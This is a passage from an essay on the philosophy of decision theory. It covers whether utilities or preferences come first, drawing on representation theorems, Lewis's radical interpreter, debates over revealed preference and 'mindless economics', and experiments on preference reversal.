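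| Rewriting | Constructivist | Structural realist |
|---|---|---|
| 9p + 1, with an adjusted rule | Same | Same |
| 10ᵖ, with multiplication | Same | Same |
| Squared credences and a risk function | Same | Different |
| 0.8 and 0.2, with utilities that depend on the state | Same | Different |

The draft is mainly about credences, but the test also applies to utilities, and it helps with the earlier puzzle about whether Nora averages her utilities u or takes the weighted geometric mean of v = eᵘ. A fixed rule turns each u into a v, and her credences and preferences stay the same. For a structural realist, these are two notations for one set of desires, so he doesn't have to find out which calculation goes on in her head. But he must also accept that "coffee is 70 per cent of the way from water to tea" is true only in the notation that uses u.

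Bob is a harder case because two descriptions fit his preferences. Either he values each further pound less, or he values every pound equally but is cautious about how strongly his desires will be satisfied. If the same caution were built into everybody, the two descriptions would differ only in notation. But if Bob could become bolder while his desire for money stayed the same, his caution is a separate part of his mind, and the descriptions conflict. We can learn this from structural realism, but not which description is true.

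Zynda proposed a more cautious realism, on which only what all the rival representations share is real. He thought they share only the order of a person's credences. It would then make sense to say that Nora thinks rain is more likely than a win, but not that she thinks it is much more likely. Meacham and Weisberg object that the size of such differences affects how people choose. You would hardly need to think about whether to stake a prize on 2 + 2 = 4 or on George W. Bush being an alien, but you would need a little longer to choose between Bush being an alien and Dick Cheney being one. The obvious explanation is that your credences are far apart in the first choice and close together in the second.

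Elliott also denies that a feature must appear in every representation to be real. We can represent the length of a plank that is m metres long by the number m or by 10ᵐ. When we join planks end to end, the m values add, but the 10ᵐ values multiply. Addition still tells us something about length, because it has a meaning once we have chosen the metre scale.

### Holmes and Moriarty

Several accounts can fit the same preferences, but Meacham and Weisberg have a more basic objection to using representation theorems to say what utilities are. Someone's preferences might fit a certain utility function even though the person doesn't have the desires it describes, just as a cash machine behaves like a hard-working bank clerk even though there is no clerk inside it.

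Suppose Sherlock Holmes maximises expected utility, and a blow to the head gives him all the credences and utilities of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences unchanged. He is now confident that a certain plan would put Irene Adler in danger, and he wants that, yet he prefers a plan that keeps her safe. A representation theorem will still assign him the credences and utilities he had before the blow.

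Desires affect more than preferences, so Holmes's new desires could be his even if they never affect what he does. He might be delighted by a report that Adler was hurt, and dread the news of her escape. Meacham and Weisberg also point out that anyone who calls the case impossible is assuming a link between desires and preferences that the theorem doesn't supply. They argue that this link is unjustified if it is an empirical claim and uninteresting if it isn't, and they go through five versions of it.

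The *actual representation view*, the boldest, holds that people's preferences satisfy the axioms and that the resulting functions describe what people believe and desire. But people reliably break the axioms in experiments, and they break them in ordinary life too. Many people would drive across town to pay $40 instead of $50 for groceries, but not to pay $2,285 instead of $2,295 for a computer. We could explain this by saying that they get special satisfaction from a bargain on groceries, but if we add a desire whenever someone seems to act against her desires, her utility function becomes whatever, combined with her beliefs, fits her preferences.

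A defender might claim only that the axioms and the functions are approximately right. Meacham and Weisberg reply to this *approximate representation view* that some rival theories, such as those with risk functions, are just as simple and predict people's preferences better. And everybody already knew the roughly true parts of expected utility theory, such as that people stake more on what they are more sure of.

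The *counterfactual representation view* holds only that if your preferences satisfied the axioms, the functions would describe your mind. We have never met anyone whose preferences satisfy all the axioms, so we have no evidence for this. Meacham and Weisberg compare it to the claim that if people were perfect utilitarians, they would have no bodily desires. They might instead have those desires and enormous willpower to resist them. The view also gives us no information about what actual people desire.

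The last two versions avoid empirical claims. On the *stipulative view*, "utility" means whatever number the theorem assigns. Nobody can refute a definition, but someone who breaks the axioms then has no utilities at all. We also can't assume that the number has anything to do with how much a person wants things. The *explicative view* offers the number as a precise replacement for the vague everyday notion, as scientists often do with everyday notions. Meacham and Weisberg agree that it is simple and precise. But a good replacement should also be fruitful and apply to most of the same cases as the original, and this one doesn't apply to ordinary people.

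### What a constructivist can answer

A constructivist can accept the definition and still hold that it is interesting. A price index is useful even though it isn't the price of anything and often differs from people's sense of how fast prices are rising. A utility function might be useful in the same way, by condensing thousands of preferences into a formula that we can use to predict other preferences, whether or not the formula resembles anything in the person's mind.

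A constructivist can also give up expected utility. Meacham and Weisberg limit their argument to theorems about expected utility, but some rival theories have representation theorems too. If Bob makes Allais's choices, we can describe him with a utility function and a risk function. This weakens the complaint that real people have no utilities in the defined sense. But Bob's utility for £20 may then depend on which theory we use. A constructivist can accept this, because he never thought there was a fact about which theory gives Bob's true utility.

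Some theorists have taken the construction further. In Savage's theory, we have to specify the states and consequences before we can ask about preferences. In another theorem, the objects of preference are programs, such as "if it is raining, take the umbrella, and otherwise leave it". If the preferences among programs satisfy suitable axioms, then there exist a set of states, a set of outcomes, a probability and a utility function that together represent them. Even the possibilities that a person supposedly has in mind are then part of the representation. This suits a constructivist, although the existence of such states doesn't show that the person divides up the world that way.

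The constructivist has more trouble with the football match. He thinks that credences of 0.5 and 0.5 describe the same facts about Nora as credences of 0.8 and 0.2, provided the utilities are adjusted to match. But suppose we ask her before the match, and she says her team will very probably win. She has already bought fireworks to celebrate. It would be odd to insist that the two descriptions are equally good. The constructivist could set her remark aside because it isn't a preference, but then his summary leaves out something everybody else would count as her opinion. Or he could use the remark to choose between the descriptions, in which case preferences are no longer his only basis for assigning credences and utilities.

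### Lewis's interpreter

The philosopher David Lewis imagined an interpreter who knows every physical fact about a person, including how her body would move in any circumstances, but starts with no information about her mind. The interpreter must work out what the person believes, desires and means. On Lewis's view, called interpretationism, having certain beliefs and desires consists in having them attributed to you under the best interpretation.

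Hattiangadi and Stefánsson explain in *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory* that Lewis thought decision theory states systematically what everybody already knows about belief, desire and choice. Under his Rationalization Principle, the interpreter should assign preferences that make sense of the person's behaviour, together with credences and utilities on which she maximises expected utility. A principle of charity also requires that the beliefs assigned to her be reasonable given her evidence.

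Neither preferences nor utilities come first in interpreting a person. Suppose Karla reaches for the cup on the left. To describe this as choosing tea over coffee, an interpreter has to assume she thinks the left cup contains tea. He therefore has to assign her beliefs, preferences and utilities together and judge how well the whole account fits what she does, rather than write down her preferences first and calculate her beliefs from them.

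This helps with the cases that troubled the constructivist. If Nora's team has won its last eight matches against weaker opponents, and she has watched them all, charity is a reason to credit her with a high credence in a win. If Holmes wakes up from the accident with Moriarty's smile and diary entries but still protects Adler, an interpreter who considers all the evidence may reasonably conclude that he wants her hurt and that something is interfering with his choices. If he shows no sign at all of the new desires, the interpreter will say that he doesn't have them, which seems right.

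### Can the interpreter succeed?

Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue that no existing representation theorem can do what this view needs. Each one either leaves the person's beliefs undetermined, sets conditions that ordinary people don't satisfy, or requires information that the interpreter couldn't get from physical facts.

Lewis relied on the Bolker–Jeffrey theorem, which leaves beliefs and desires underdetermined by preferences. As with Nora's picnic, Karla's preferences can fit one account on which she thinks cloud more likely than sun and another on which she thinks the opposite. Lewis accepted that some desires are indeterminate, such as the confused desires of a compulsive thief. But most people have a definite, unconfused opinion about whether sun or cloud is more likely. We could remove the ambiguity by requiring that Karla's utilities have no limits, though it would be strange if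 nobody could have beliefs unless she could always imagine something better.

Savage's theorem does give unique credences, but it applies to hardly anyone. It requires a person to have preferences among all possible ways of assigning consequences to states, including constant acts, which have the same consequence in every state. Gaifman and Liu later showed that two constant acts are enough. Even so, if Karla thinks that a meteorite might wipe out humanity, she must have a preference about an act that has the same consequence whether this happens or humanity survives for another 200,000 years. No such act is possible, and no sensible person thinks it is. It is implausible that Karla must have a preference about it to have ordinary desires, such as wanting a cup of tea.

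Other theorists have obtained unique credences by adding to Jeffrey's theory. James Joyce adds a separate relation of being more confident in one proposition than another. This works, but Joyce does not derive the relation from preferences, so the interpreter would have to know some of Karla's beliefs before starting. Bradley adds preferences about conditional propositions. Karla might rather learn that if there is chicken for dinner, there will be white wine, than that if there is beef, there will be beer. We can offer her chicken with white wine or beef with beer, but it is hard to think of a choice that would reveal her preference between the two conditionals.

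An interpreter who doesn't yet understand a person's language can't simply ask her what she believes and desires. The philosopher Donald Davidson tried to solve this problem by having the interpreter observe which sentences she would rather have true, before he knows what they mean. Davidson thought the interpreter could use the pattern of her preferences to identify the expression for "not both" and build "and", "or" and "not" out of it. But the conditionals that Bradley needs can't be built from "not both", so the method cannot find them. The Bolker–Jeffrey theorem also requires more propositions than any language has sentences.

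An interpretationist may reply that we can use the principle of charity to settle what decision theory leaves open. If Karla has seen a forecast of cloud, we should choose the account on which she expects cloud. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson answer that the interpreter must already know what Karla takes her evidence to be, and what she believed before she got it, to apply charity.

This answer is weaker than their criticism of the theorems. It would be decisive if the interpreter had to finish one stage before starting the next, but he could instead compare complete accounts of Karla, each covering her evidence, her earlier beliefs and her desires, and look for the one that makes the best sense of her whole life. The reply lacks a proof that one account would win, or that any remaining ties would only concern matters on which Karla has no definite view. Lewis thought that if worse ambiguities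 remained, we had not yet found all the constraints on a good interpretation. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson consider it foolhardy to count on finding them.

Lewis needed the interpreter to succeed from physical facts alone because he wanted to show that facts about minds are nothing over and above physical facts. Someone who only wants to deny that preferences come first can let the interpreter use much more, including what Karla says, what she notices and what frightens her. The interpreter can then often tell whether she expects sun or cloud, but partly from evidence other than her preferences.

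## Are preferences choices or states of mind, and can they explain action?

Lewis's interpreter treated Karla's choices as evidence of her preferences. Some economists think preferences are just choices. On their behavioural interpretation, "Karla prefers tea to coffee" means she chooses tea, or would choose it, when she can have either. On the mental interpretation, it means she ranks tea above coffee in her mind, which is usually why she chooses it.

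Someone can think that preferences are states of mind and still deny that utilities are prior to them. Moscati (2023), in *Behavioural and heuristic models are as-if models too*, distinguishes two accounts of how someone, say Nora, might choose a lottery ticket. On Bernoulli's account, she works out the expected utility of each ticket and takes the ticket with the highest. On von Neumann and Morgenstern's, she ranks the tickets and takes the one at the top. A theorist can construct a utility function from her ranking, but that function plays no part in her decision. Both accounts describe something in Nora's mind, but only Bernoulli's includes utilities.

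### Samuelson's starting point

Hicks and Allen did without cardinal utility, but they still assumed that the more apples a person has, the fewer pears she will give up for another apple. In 1938 Samuelson asked what reason there was to believe this, other than that it leads to plausible predictions about what people buy. He complained that even the most modern analysis showed "vestigial traces of the utility concept".

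Samuelson proposed to start from purchases instead. His main postulate was that someone who selects one batch of goods over another does not also select the second over the first. Suppose apples and pears cost £1 each, and Nora spends £6 on three of each. Apples then go up to £2, and she now has £9 to spend, so she can still afford the same fruit. If she spent the £9 on more than three apples and the rest on pears, that fruit would have cost less than £6 at the old prices. Four apples and one pear, for example, cost £9 now but would have cost £5 before. Nora could have bought any such combination then but chose three of each, so by Samuelson's postulate she won't choose one now, when she can still have three of each. We can therefore predict that she won't buy more apples than before, without mentioning what she wants or enjoys.

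It is less clear that Samuelson meant to deny that preferences are mental. In his 1938 article he wrote of "dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis". But later that year, in a passage that Wong quotes, he wrote that his starting point led to a theory with all the elements of the previous analysis, which suggests he was giving that analysis a new foundation rather than rejecting it. Guala reports that some recent scholars doubt Samuelson was ever a committed behaviourist. The phrase "revealed preference" doesn't appear in the 1938 article. Samuelson introduced it ten years later, and it suggests that choices are evidence of preferences rather than the preferences themselves.

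In his 1970 Nobel lecture, Samuelson defended talk of maximising by comparing economics with physics. A physicist may say that Galileo's ball rolls down a slope as if to minimise a certain integral. Nobody thinks the ball is trying to do this, but the description helps the physicist predict its path. Similarly, an economist can say that a shopper buys fruit as if to maximise utility.

### "Mindless economics"

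The most uncompromising recent defence of the behavioural interpretation comes from two Princeton economists, Gul and Pesendorfer (2005), in *The Case for Mindless Economics*. Dietrich and List identify three claims in their essay:

- **Evidence:** economists should test their theories only against evidence about what people choose.
- **Content:** an economic theory consists only of its implications for choice, so two theories with the same implications are the same theory.
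- **Method:** economists should represent people's choices, ideally as the maximisation of some function.

The best argument for these claims starts with what economists want to know. A government planning to raise the tax on petrol needs to know how much less petrol people will buy. Some drivers will calculate the cost of each trip, others will take the bus out of irritation, and others will keep driving from habit. If two theories of these drivers predict different sales, economists can use sales figures to decide between them. If the theories predict the same sales whatever happens to taxes, prices and incomes, the difference between them doesn't matter to the government. Either way, economists don't need to study the drivers' states of mind.

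This also explains why Gul and Pesendorfer don't think that psychology can refute economics. If psychologists proved that nobody calculates expected utilities, an economist who said only that people choose *as if* they did could accept the result. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib (2006), agreed that findings about one subject can't contradict a theory about another, just as a study of cats can't disprove a theorem about prime numbers. But he complained that Gul and Pesendorfer come close to separating economics from psychology by definition.

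Gul and Pesendorfer's "The Case for Mindless Economics" leaves more room for psychology than its title suggests. As the blog Noahpinion (2015) points out, Gul and Pesendorfer are happy for psychological insights to inspire economic models. They object to using findings about minds and brains to reject a model or to set new standards of welfare, such as happiness.

The petrol argument works if we know what drivers would do at every possible tax. In practice, we have figures for a few taxes in a few years, and theories that fit all of these figures may predict different responses to a new tax. Knowing whether people drive from habit or calculation may then be our best guide to which theory to trust.

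### The polite guest

Sen objected that the same choice can mean different things on different menus. In an example that Dietrich and List retell, a guest at a dinner party can take a large, a medium or a small apple. At home he would take the large one, but here he politely takes the medium one. If someone has already taken the large apple, he takes the small one.

The guest violates alpha, because he chooses the medium apple from the full menu but not from the smaller one. So no preference ordering over apples fits his choices. They still make sense, because taking the medium apple is modest when a larger one is available and greedy otherwise.

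A behavioural theorist can reply that we described the options badly. "Taking the medium apple and leaving a larger one" is a different option from "taking the medium apple and leaving only a smaller one", and once we distinguish them the guest's choices no longer conflict. But then we have to decide which differences count, and the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Objects of revealed preference* (2019), knows of no good way to do this. He points out that someone might choose an apple over a banana because it is on the left, or because it is a Monday afternoon in Paris. If we include every such detail, no option ever appears on two menus, so any choices are consistent. If we include only the kind of fruit, we misrepresent anyone who cares about anything else.

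The natural answer is to include whatever matters to the guest. But what matters to him is a fact about his mind, and we need to know it before we can say what his choices reveal.

Several motives also fit the same choices. He may follow a rule of politeness, or he may want the other guests to think well of him. We could find out which by leaving him alone with the apples, since a guest who only wants approval should then take the large one. Gul and Pesendorfer could accept this test, because it observes a choice. But nobody would think of the test without a hypothesis about the guest's motives.

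### Choices without beliefs, and preferences without choices

The philosopher Daniel Hausman argues that choices reveal preferences only if we know what the person believes. Guala illustrates this with two men who have opposite preferences but both have dinner at Pizza Bella Napoli. Tony prefers Pizza Vesuvio but thinks it is closed tonight. Vincent prefers Bella Napoli and thinks both restaurants are open.

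The preference behind a choice can matter a great deal. In another of Guala's examples, neither Tony nor Vince gives money for the neighbourhood Christmas fair. Tony would like a fair but expects nobody else to contribute, while Vince hates Christmas fairs. If the organisers promised to return the money unless enough people gave, Tony might well contribute, but Vince still wouldn't.

Defining beliefs by choices as well is difficult because, as Guala points out, we can work out a person's beliefs from their behaviour only if we already know their preferences, which are what we wanted to find. Ramsey's and Savage's methods derive both together, but they start from preferences among gambles. We can treat Tony's walk to Bella Napoli as a choice between gambles only if we know which outcomes he thinks it might lead to.

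Another repair is to describe a person's options in a way that fits what she believes about them. Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, recommends this to behavioural theorists and considers it only a small concession to mentalism. Schwarz doubts that it is enough. Suppose you know that one cup contains water and the other petrol, but you mix them up and pick the petrol. "Taking the water" and "taking the petrol" seem to fit your beliefs about what is on offer, yet you don't prefer petrol. A description like "taking the cup on the left" would avoid the mistake. But your choice may also depend on *how* confident you are that the left cup contains water. Savage's theory can represent this, but then we need your credences to explain your choice.

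Hausman also points out that we have preferences about things we can never choose. Nora would rather it were sunny on the day of her picnic, and that her great-grandfather had survived the war. A behavioural theorist can say that she *would* choose these things if she could, but sometimes having the choice would change what she was choosing. Suppose Nora's brother is on trial, and she wants the jury to acquit him because the evidence has convinced it that he is innocent. If she could choose the verdict, it would no longer be the jury's verdict on the evidence. She clearly has this preference, but no choice of hers could satisfy it.

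Hausman thinks a preference is a *total comparative evaluation*. Nora prefers lentils to beef if she judges lentils better after considering everything relevant. She may enjoy beef more, but she thinks eating it is wrong, and her preference reflects both. That preference leads to a choice only when combined with her beliefs about what is on each plate.

On this view, preferences are states of mind, but utilities need not explain them. Nora can judge that lentils are better than beef without giving either a score, just as a teacher can judge that one essay is better than another before marking them. If her evaluations are complete and transitive, a utility function may be just a record of them.

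### Does greater utility explain a choice?

One objection to the behavioural interpretation is that it makes explanations empty. Suppose we explain Nora's choice of tea by saying that it had more utility for her than coffee. The objection goes:

1. For Nora to prefer tea to coffee is just for her to choose tea over coffee.
2. For tea to have more utility than coffee for her is just for her to prefer tea to coffee.
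3. So for tea to have more utility is just for her to choose tea over coffee.
4. A fact cannot explain itself.
5. So the greater utility of tea cannot explain why she chose it.

Hausman would reject the first premise. He can say that Nora chose tea because she judged it better. Her judgment explains her choice, and adding that tea had more utility wouldn't explain anything further. A realist about utility rejects the second premise, because he thinks tea's utility is a fact about her desires that helps produce her preference. So even if the objection refutes the behavioural interpretation, it doesn't show that utilities come first.

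A behavioural theorist can also question the first premise, since few people would say that a preference is a single choice. More plausibly, Nora's preference is a disposition to choose tea in a range of circumstances, and this morning's choice is one instance of it. But this disposition may seem to explain her choice no better. In a play by Molière, a candidate doctor explains that opium makes people sleep because it has a *virtus dormitiva*, a power to make people sleep.

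Guala agrees that the answer is useless if we want to know how opium works. But it would be informative if a patient had fallen asleep after both a dose of opium and a dull lecture, and we wanted to know which was responsible. Similarly, knowing that a vase is fragile gives us a reason to handle it with care, even if we learn nothing about its molecules. Tony's preference for Pizza Vesuvio explains why he usually eats there and what he would do if it raised its price by five dollars. But if Vince would take the same amount of cocaine at any price, Guala thinks the theory of choice doesn't cover his habit.

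A disposition can have different causes on different occasions. After getting food poisoning, Tony refuses pepperoni pizza three times. The first time he feels sick at the thought of it, the second time he remembers the illness and decides against the pizza, and the third time he refuses out of habit. On all three occasions, he prefers not to eat it.

Sometimes the causes aren't psychological at all. Suppose a buyer ranks three cars on comfort, speed and price, with 1 as the best rank:

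| | Car X | Car Y | Car Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Speed | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Price | 3 | 1 | 2 |

To save effort, the buyer compares two cars at a time and picks whichever wins on more of the three features. She then prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. A hiring committee would have the same cycle of preferences if its three members ranked three job candidates as the three features rank the cars, and it decided between two candidates at a time by majority vote. We might help the buyer by asking her to think harder about how much each feature matters, but to help the committee we should change its voting rules. Economists also apply the theory to animals. Hermit crabs that receive electric shocks are more reluctant to leave a good shell than a poor one.

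Guala concludes that preferences are dispositions to choose, given certain beliefs, and that different things can produce these dispositions. Preferences are not behaviour, nor are they, in general, mental states. Psychologists can explain why people have the preferences they do, while economists use the preferences to explain choices.

This answers the charge of emptiness, but it gives up strict behaviourism, because whether a preference leads to a choice now depends partly on beliefs. A disposition also explains an event only because something about the person, animal or committee causes the event. An economist who says a preference is only a pattern of past choices can't appeal to that cause.

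Someone who takes preferences to be choices can still say that a utility function predicts new choices as well as summarizing old ones. If Bob will pay at most £20 for an even chance of £100, the curve fitted to that price also predicts that he'll pay at most £4 for a one-in-four chance of £100. We haven't seen him make that second choice, so the prediction could be wrong.

According to Buchak's 2009 review of *Decision Theory and Rationality*, the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez argues in the book that if utility only measures the preferences that choices reveal, it can't restrict what an agent should choose in novel situations or explain what causes her choices, and it can predict them only in a limited way.

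Suppose we offer Bob a choice between £50 and a weekend in Cardiff, where he has never been. His curve has no number for Cardiff, and we can add one afterwards to fit whatever he chooses. To predict his choice, we would need to know what he likes about other cities. The quarter chance of £100 was also new to him, but we could use the curve to predict his choice there. So the doubt is serious for new kinds of outcome, but less so for new combinations of outcomes the person has already ranked. Even for new combinations, we need a reason to expect Bob's pattern of choices to continue, and the curve doesn't provide one.

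### Dietrich and List's case for mental preferences

Dietrich and List think four misconceptions lie behind mindless economics. One is that a science has a fixed stock of evidence. Biologists once had no microscopes, and physicists found evidence of the Higgs boson long after they had predicted it. Economists may likewise come to use verbal reports or physiological measurements. Schipper (2009) argues in *How Mindless is Standard Economics Really?* that standard economics already uses evidence other than choices, because it has content that no general choice procedure could reveal.

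A second misconception is that a theory can only be about its evidence. Archaeologists dig up broken pots, but their theories are about the people who used them. So even if choices were the only evidence economists had, their theories could still be about minds.

Something can exist even if we can't observe it. We never see electrons directly, only the trails they leave in a cloud chamber, but few people doubt that electrons exist.

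The fourth misconception is that economists must represent people as maximising something. Dietrich and List compare this to Kant's assumption that space must be Euclidean, which turned out to be false. The economist Herbert Simon proposed that people look for an option that is good enough, and the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer proposed that they follow simple rules of thumb. These theories may be wrong, but we should find out by testing them.

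Dietrich and List use the first two points to separate two theses that are both called "revealed preference". One is that choices are the only evidence for theories in economics. The other is that choices and patterns of choice are the only things in those theories that we should take to be real. Somebody could accept the first and reject the second, just as an archaeologist whose only evidence is pots can still believe that potters existed. Dietrich and List reject both, but they allow that an economist might coherently adopt the thesis about evidence to mark the border between economics and psychology. They think the thesis about what is real is much harder to defend.

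They also have a positive argument:

1. Our best theories of economic decisions include things that play the role of preferences or beliefs.
2. In a normal science, we should provisionally treat whatever our best theories are committed to as real, unless we have independent reasons to doubt those theories.
3. Economics is a normal science.
4. So we should provisionally treat these preferences and beliefs as real.

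Preferences motivate action, and beliefs represent the world. Dietrich and List assume that a state's playing such a role is good evidence that it is mental. Guala objects that this test is too easy to pass. If anything that plays the role of a preference is mental, then a hiring committee has mental states because of its voting rules, and an economist can accept "mental" preferences without learning any psychology. But economists were arguing about whether to study how people's minds produce their choices, and calling preferences mental in this weak sense doesn't settle that.

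The argument also gives little support to the idea that utilities are prior to preferences. Dietrich and List count utility functions among the things that may play the role of preferences. However, they hold that accepting a theory commits us only to what all its acceptable interpretations have in common, and they agree that an agent's choices fit infinitely many von Neumann–Morgenstern utility functions. What these functions share, including the ratios of utility differences, may just reflect the agent's preferences among lotteries. So we can accept the whole argument and conclude that Nora really ranks the tickets in her mind, without supposing that any quantity of utility makes her rank them that way.

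### Thoma's defence of the behavioural interpretation

Mentalists often say that only their interpretation makes sense of everyday explanations, such as "I drank from the mug because I wanted coffee and thought there was coffee in it." If decision theory is a more exact version of such explanations, its preferences should be states of mind, like wanting coffee.

Thoma argues that this gets things the wrong way round. In the everyday explanation, I desire *that I drink some coffee*. The preferences in decision theory are about much more specific things, such as drinking coffee in the morning, on a day when I'm not running late and there is enough left for my flatmate. They have to be specific because, as the polite guest showed, a person's choices may look inconsistent if we leave out something she cares about. So the mentalist has to say that I have a mental ranking of these detailed possibilities.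 Thoma finds this implausible even for many choices that people make deliberately and for good reasons.

She thinks that simpler attitudes, such as wanting coffee and not wanting to be late, explain my behaviour. Decision theory can help us discover these attitudes. If I drink the coffee when the pot is full but leave it when there is only one cup left, then the amount left matters to me, and we may infer that I care about my flatmate. For this purpose we can treat my preferences as patterns of choice, without supposing that each detailed preference is a separate state of mind.

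The behavioural interpretation also lets us apply decision theory more widely. People act from habit, impulse, duty and careful calculation, and researchers have usefully applied the theory to rats and pigeons. We can study people and animals in the same way, without settling what goes on in their minds, if their choices are consistent enough.

A mentalist can answer that we often have attitudes to things we've never thought about. Nora may have believed for years that there are no elephants in her kitchen without ever thinking about it. She may also rank detailed options when she needs to. If she spends months choosing between a job in Leeds with a raise and one in Lisbon, she surely compares the two jobs in detail. Thoma's argument is more convincing for the morning coffee than for decisions like this.

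Thoma treats preferences as patterns of choice rather than mental states, but she can still hold that mental states explain choice. Simpler attitudes, such as a desire for coffee or concern for a flatmate, explain the preferences. These attitudes aren't utilities, because decision theory assigns utilities to the same detailed outcomes that preferences are about, and Thoma extends her argument against mental preferences to utilities too. The simpler desires need not have numerical values.

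### Do behavioural economists describe real thinking?

Economists have long defended expected utility theory as an "as if" model. Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage wrote in 1948 that people "behave as if they calculated and compared expected utility", whether or not they do. Many behavioural economists object that a good theory should identify the real causes of behaviour, and think their own theories do this better. Moscati argues that those theories are "as if" models too.

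Moscati's main target is cumulative prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky published in 1992. In this theory, people value outcomes as gains or losses from some starting point and distort the probabilities. For gains, the calculation is the same as with Buchak's risk function, so even Bob's gamble with three outcomes takes several steps of arithmetic. Hardly anyone does such sums before choosing. Moscati adds that it would be odd if they did, because Bob would have to know the true probability to distort it, and then use the distorted one anyway.

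Gigerenzer and his colleagues proposed a simpler process, the priority heuristic. You first compare the worst prizes of two lotteries. If they differ by at least a tenth of the highest prize in either lottery, you take the lottery with the better worst prize. If not, you compare the chances of the worst prizes, and then, if those are also close, the best prizes. In Allais's first choice, the worst prizes are $0 in L₁ and $1 million in L₂, and a tenth of the highest prize is $500,000. So you take L₂, as many people do, without assigning any utilities.

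But according to the theory, when one lottery's expected payment is at least twice the other's, people skip this rule and take the lottery with the higher expected payment. This applies to Allais's second choice, where the expected payments are $500,000 for L₃ and $110,000 for L₄, so the theory again predicts the popular choice, L₃. But people would have to work out the expected payments to know which rule to use, and Moscati thinks they rarely do this either.

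Someone who wants to treat preferences, but not utilities, as mental states might adopt von Neumann and Morgenstern's account, on which Nora only ranks the tickets. Moscati thinks this is also an "as if" story. Real people's rankings have gaps and cycles and change with the type of choice. For example, people seem to be more cautious when they insure their homes than when they insure their cars. Psychologists also explain risky choices by personality, intelligence and mood, which aren't part of the ranking account.

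This challenges Dietrich and List's second premise. If psychologists, behavioural economists and Gigerenzer's followers all have respectable theories that assume different things about the mind, it isn't clear which of those things we should treat as real. Moscati therefore adopts what he calls "as-if mentalism", which keeps mental terms but takes no position on whether they describe what happens in people's heads. On this view, stories about preferences and utilities can help economists organise their thinking and predict choices even if the stories are false.

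Moscati may be too quick to dismiss unconscious processes. He thinks calling a calculation unconscious is only a less transparent way of saying that people choose as if they made it. But a child who can't do long division can catch a ball, so her nervous system must respond to the ball's speed and direction in some way she can't describe. Difficulty with sums on paper is therefore weak evidence about what people calculate unconsciously. Moscati is right that we can't establish such a process just by showing that a formula fits people's choices, but we might also find evidence of it in how long they take to choose or in recordings of their brains.

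## Do experiments find preferences or utilities that exist before choice?

So far we have mostly assumed that people, including Nora, have settled preferences for a utility function to represent. We should check this before asking what explains those preferences. Psychologists and economists have tested the assumption by measuring the same preference in different ways. They have also looked for something like utility in people's feelings and in the brains of monkeys.

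### Choosing and pricing

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, gave students pairs of bets like this one:

| | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 99% chance of $4 | 1% chance of $1 | $3.95 |
| Long shot | 33% chance of $16 | 67% chance of $2 | $3.94 |

Someone who prefers the safe bet should choose it over the long shot and should also ask a higher price to sell it. In the first experiment, 173 students chose between the bets in each pair. About an hour later, they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. In 42.5 per cent of cases, a student chose the safe bet but put a higher price on the long shot. The opposite combination occurred in only 3.1 per cent of cases. Psychologists call this pattern preference reversal.

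Those students only imagined playing the bets, so they may not have tried very hard. Lichtenstein and Slovic therefore ran an experiment with 14 students who played for real money on a roulette wheel. The experimenter bought a bet only if a randomly selected offer was at least as high as the student's price, and then paid the offer, so students did best by naming an honest price. The usual reversal still occurred in 32 per cent of cases and the opposite one in 5 per cent.

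The experimenter then tried to talk eleven of these students out of their answers. Six gave in after a little persuasion. Three more changed their minds when he showed how he could exploit them by selling them the long shot at their own high price, swapping it for the safe bet they liked better, buying that back at their own low price, and starting again. The last two insisted that their answers reflected how they really felt.

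In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, the economists Grether and Plott (1979) openly set out to discredit the psychologists' work as applied to economics. They expected better incentives and stricter controls to eliminate the reversals or at least make them much rarer, but the reversals persisted. *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) similarly reports that people choosing between delayed payments tend to choose the earlier one but put a higher value on the later one.

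Lichtenstein and Slovic thought people set a price by starting with the prize and adjusting it downward, usually not far enough. This inflates the price of a long shot because its prize is large. When people choose between two bets, they have no such starting point and can compare the chances directly. An experiment with 49 pairs of bets supported this explanation. The relative size of the prizes affected the prices students set but not their choices, while the possible losses affected their choices but not their prices. One student said he had looked at the odds when choosing and at the prizes when setting prices.

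Slovic and others concluded that people often construct their preferences while answering questions about them. In 1990, Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler compared this view to that of a baseball umpire who said of balls and strikes, "They ain't nothing till I call them."

This view differs from constructivism, despite the similar name. Constructivists think that we construct *utilities* from preferences, and they can accept that those preferences were settled long ago. The umpire's view is awkward for them too, because on that view there may be no preferences to start from until somebody asks.

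### Could noise explain the reversals?

People sometimes give different answers to the same question, so we should expect some reversals even if their preferences never change. Lichtenstein and Slovic tested a simple model of this. In the model, a student truly prefers the safe bet with probability p, and she reports the wrong preference with one fixed probability when choosing and another when pricing. We can calculate p(1 − p) from how often each combination of answers occurs. In the first experiment it comes to 0.295, but p(1 − p) can never exceed 0.25, so the model cannot be right.

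This model assumes that errors are equally likely whichever bet the student prefers and however strongly she prefers it. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues, 2026) assumes less. Suppose everybody slightly prefers the long shot. If choices are very noisy, 45 per cent of people may still choose the safe bet. If prices are less noisy, perhaps only 10 per cent will price it higher. The safe bet then looks much more popular when people choose than when they set prices, although nobody's preference has changed.

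O'Donoghue and colleagues applied this idea to 323 earlier experiments. Even under their strongest assumptions about noise, they could rule out stable preferences in only 20 per cent of those experiments. In another 424 experiments, which had recorded choices and valuations from the same people, the figure was 12 per cent.

But these tests are weak because they use only the overall proportions of people who favour each option. When O'Donoghue and colleagues compared each person's choices with that person's own valuations, they rejected stable preferences in about 80 per cent of 84 groups of experiments. People were more cautious when choosing in roughly half the groups and more cautious when setting values in the other half, which doesn't fit the usual account that people are more cautious when they choose. The test assumes that preferences and noise follow a bell curve, but the valuations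 were lopsided, so some of the rejections may be due to that assumption.

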